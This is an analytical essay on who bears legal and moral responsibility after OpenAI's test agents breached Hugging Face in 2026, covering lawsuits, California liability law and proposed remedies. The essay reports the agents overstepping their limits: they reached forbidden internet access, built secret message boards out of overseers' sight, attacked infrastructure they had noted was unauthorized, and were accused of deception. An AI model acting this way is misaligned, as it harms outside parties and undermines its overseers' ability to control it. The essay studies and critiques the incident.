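In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could have predicted. He concluded that nobody is responsible for such behavior, because it would be unfair to blame those people and we can't sensibly blame the machine.

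There may be a small gap of this kind here. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or set out to train a model that would build secret message boards. But Matthias's argument depends on the operator being unable to predict or control the behavior, and OpenAI had seen both message boards and forbidden internet access weeks before the attack. It could have stopped the tests without knowing what the agents would do next.

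The case better fits what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that no one person seems to have made it. One team noticed the message board in May, on-call staff let a run continue in June, and other people restarted the tests in July. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew. The same problem arises in companies that have no AI, and it is one reason the law lets us hold the company itself responsible.

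In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described something like the opposite of a gap. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the system and its makers. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

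OpenAI's nearest equivalent to that driver is the on-call staff who advised in June that there was no need to stop the run. So far the company hasn't named or blamed them, and has described the problem as a weakness in how it passed on warnings.

Salvaggio and Khlaaf fear that the machine will absorb blame to protect the humans, the reverse of what Elish described. Blaming a model does little to protect the company, though, because the company owns the model. OpenAI gave up its own research when it locked IM1 away and stopped work on the models derived from it.

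### Can OpenAI argue that the AI did it?

No employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but this doesn't put the damage outside the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the state's general rule in an analysis of a recent bill. People are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as well as for those they cause on purpose. Douglas Wood, a retired partner at a large law firm, applies the same principle to this attack in *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?* He argues that autonomy may complicate questions about what caused the harm and who could have foreseen it, but does not remove the duty to take reasonable care. (He also uses the article to promote his new thriller about a manipulative AI, so OpenAI isn't the only one to have found a use for the attack.)

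California has gone further with the bill the committee was analyzing, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not defend themselves by arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

OpenAI cannot argue that its agents acted on their own, but this restriction is narrow. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have predicted its agents would chain together several unknown flaws, which could bring much of the rogue story back into court. California is stricter with dog owners, who are liable for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone before and they had no reason to expect it.

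Another difficulty is that hacking laws generally require knowledge or intent. As Hutchins told Straight Arrow, "it's that you knowingly hack a website". No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

### The lawsuits and investigations

Officials have directed their response almost entirely at OpenAI. CyberScoop reported the August letter and the Alabama subpoena listed in the table below. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls broke consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to Sam Altman with questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

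| Date in 2026 | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter asking OpenAI for more details |
| August 24 | Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena |
| September | California's attorney general | Subpoena |
| September 29 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | Lawsuit |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | Lawsuit |

LASST sued under California's hacking and unfair competition laws and wants a court order against further unauthorized access. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), its founder says he wants legal ways to tie such harms "back to a responsible human" or company. To show that it has standing to sue, LASST argues that the attack forced it to divert work and resources. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents'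 Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

The group makes two allegations to address the knowledge problem. The first is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "willful blindness", which roughly means deliberately avoiding the truth. That looks hard to prove from the published record, because the June alert concerned OpenAI's own network. The second is that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face without permission.

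Courts often treat what an employee knows as known to the employer, but software isn't an employee, and it's far from clear that a company can know something through its AI. If the court accepts that it can, the agent's statement that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" becomes evidence against OpenAI. LASST would then have made the company more liable by attributing more of a mind to its models, the opposite of what the pie metaphor implies. OpenAI's lawyers could respond with Salvaggio's argument that such a sentence is only a "text string".

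Reporters also used "rogue" when covering this lawsuit. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes OpenAI as failing to rein in hundreds of rogue agents. Here the word makes the company look worse, much as saying that a police department knew about a rogue officer makes the department look worse.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the word only to mock it, dismissing "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", though it also describes the agents as autonomous and unpredictable and accuses them of deceptive behavior. It seems to see no conflict between attributing the attack to the agents and calling it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

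It argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the public, and that OpenAI misled people by claiming to test its models in secure, closely monitored environments. The second claim is the more unusual response to the word "rogue" because it concerns what the company told people before anything escaped.

The state writes in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. But in its published August reports, OpenAI says it got its own alert on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials the next day.

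OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that California wants a court order, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the fines would total about $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one.

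Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This excuse shifts the problem from OpenAI to the whole industry, rather than to the AI. It may not help much in court, because OpenAI could have foreseen a danger that every lab has identified.

No ruling or settlement had been reported in either case by early December. Hugging Face, the most obvious victim, isn't a plaintiff in either. Its chief executive reacted to the news in July by thanking OpenAI's team and calling it "quite mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously.

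Four months of investigations and lawsuits suggest that the word "rogue" did not protect OpenAI. They don't prove that the word had no effect, since we can't know what would have happened if the July headlines had been different, and prosecutors read more than headlines.

### Which remedies follow?

The choice of words could matter more for new laws than for blame. Klonick argues that if people think the problem is an overly powerful machine, they will ask for a way to turn it off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to suspend or shut down their systems.

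A kill switch would have done little in July, because OpenAI could already stop the agents but needed to notice them sooner. Klonick would rather have mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, security standards and clear liability for harm to others. By her own description, however, the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, so it differs less from her proposals than she suggests.

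Toner describes the attack in the opposite way but makes similar proposals. She suggests testing the best models inside each company every few months, whether or not the company plans to release them, and eventually borrowing ideas from other industries, such as the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. If someone who thinks an AI conceived the attack and someone who thinks OpenAI left a security gap both want outside inspection, lawmakers may not need to settle that disagreement before acting.

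They do disagree about what would be enough. Klonick concludes, "Congress should regulate the door." That suits a test environment, where a company can add more doors and watch them, better than it suits a commercial agent, which needs internet access and passwords to do what customers want. With a commercial agent, a lot depends on whether the model stays within its instructions when it could do otherwise.

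OpenAI treats the attack as a failure of both security and alignment. Its technical report draws separate lessons for each, and its plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The alignment work includes teaching models to distrust unauthorized instructions, like the "GO" that one agent took as permission. Even if the diagnosis is "misaligned models," fixing them is still OpenAI's job.

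So far, outsiders have little power to check what OpenAI does. Toner wrote in July that no existing policy on the most advanced models would have required OpenAI to report the attack, even to the government. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warned that Europe's reporting rules may not cover IM1, because it was an internal model. On September 29, the day LASST sued, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and does not assign any public authority to receive reports.
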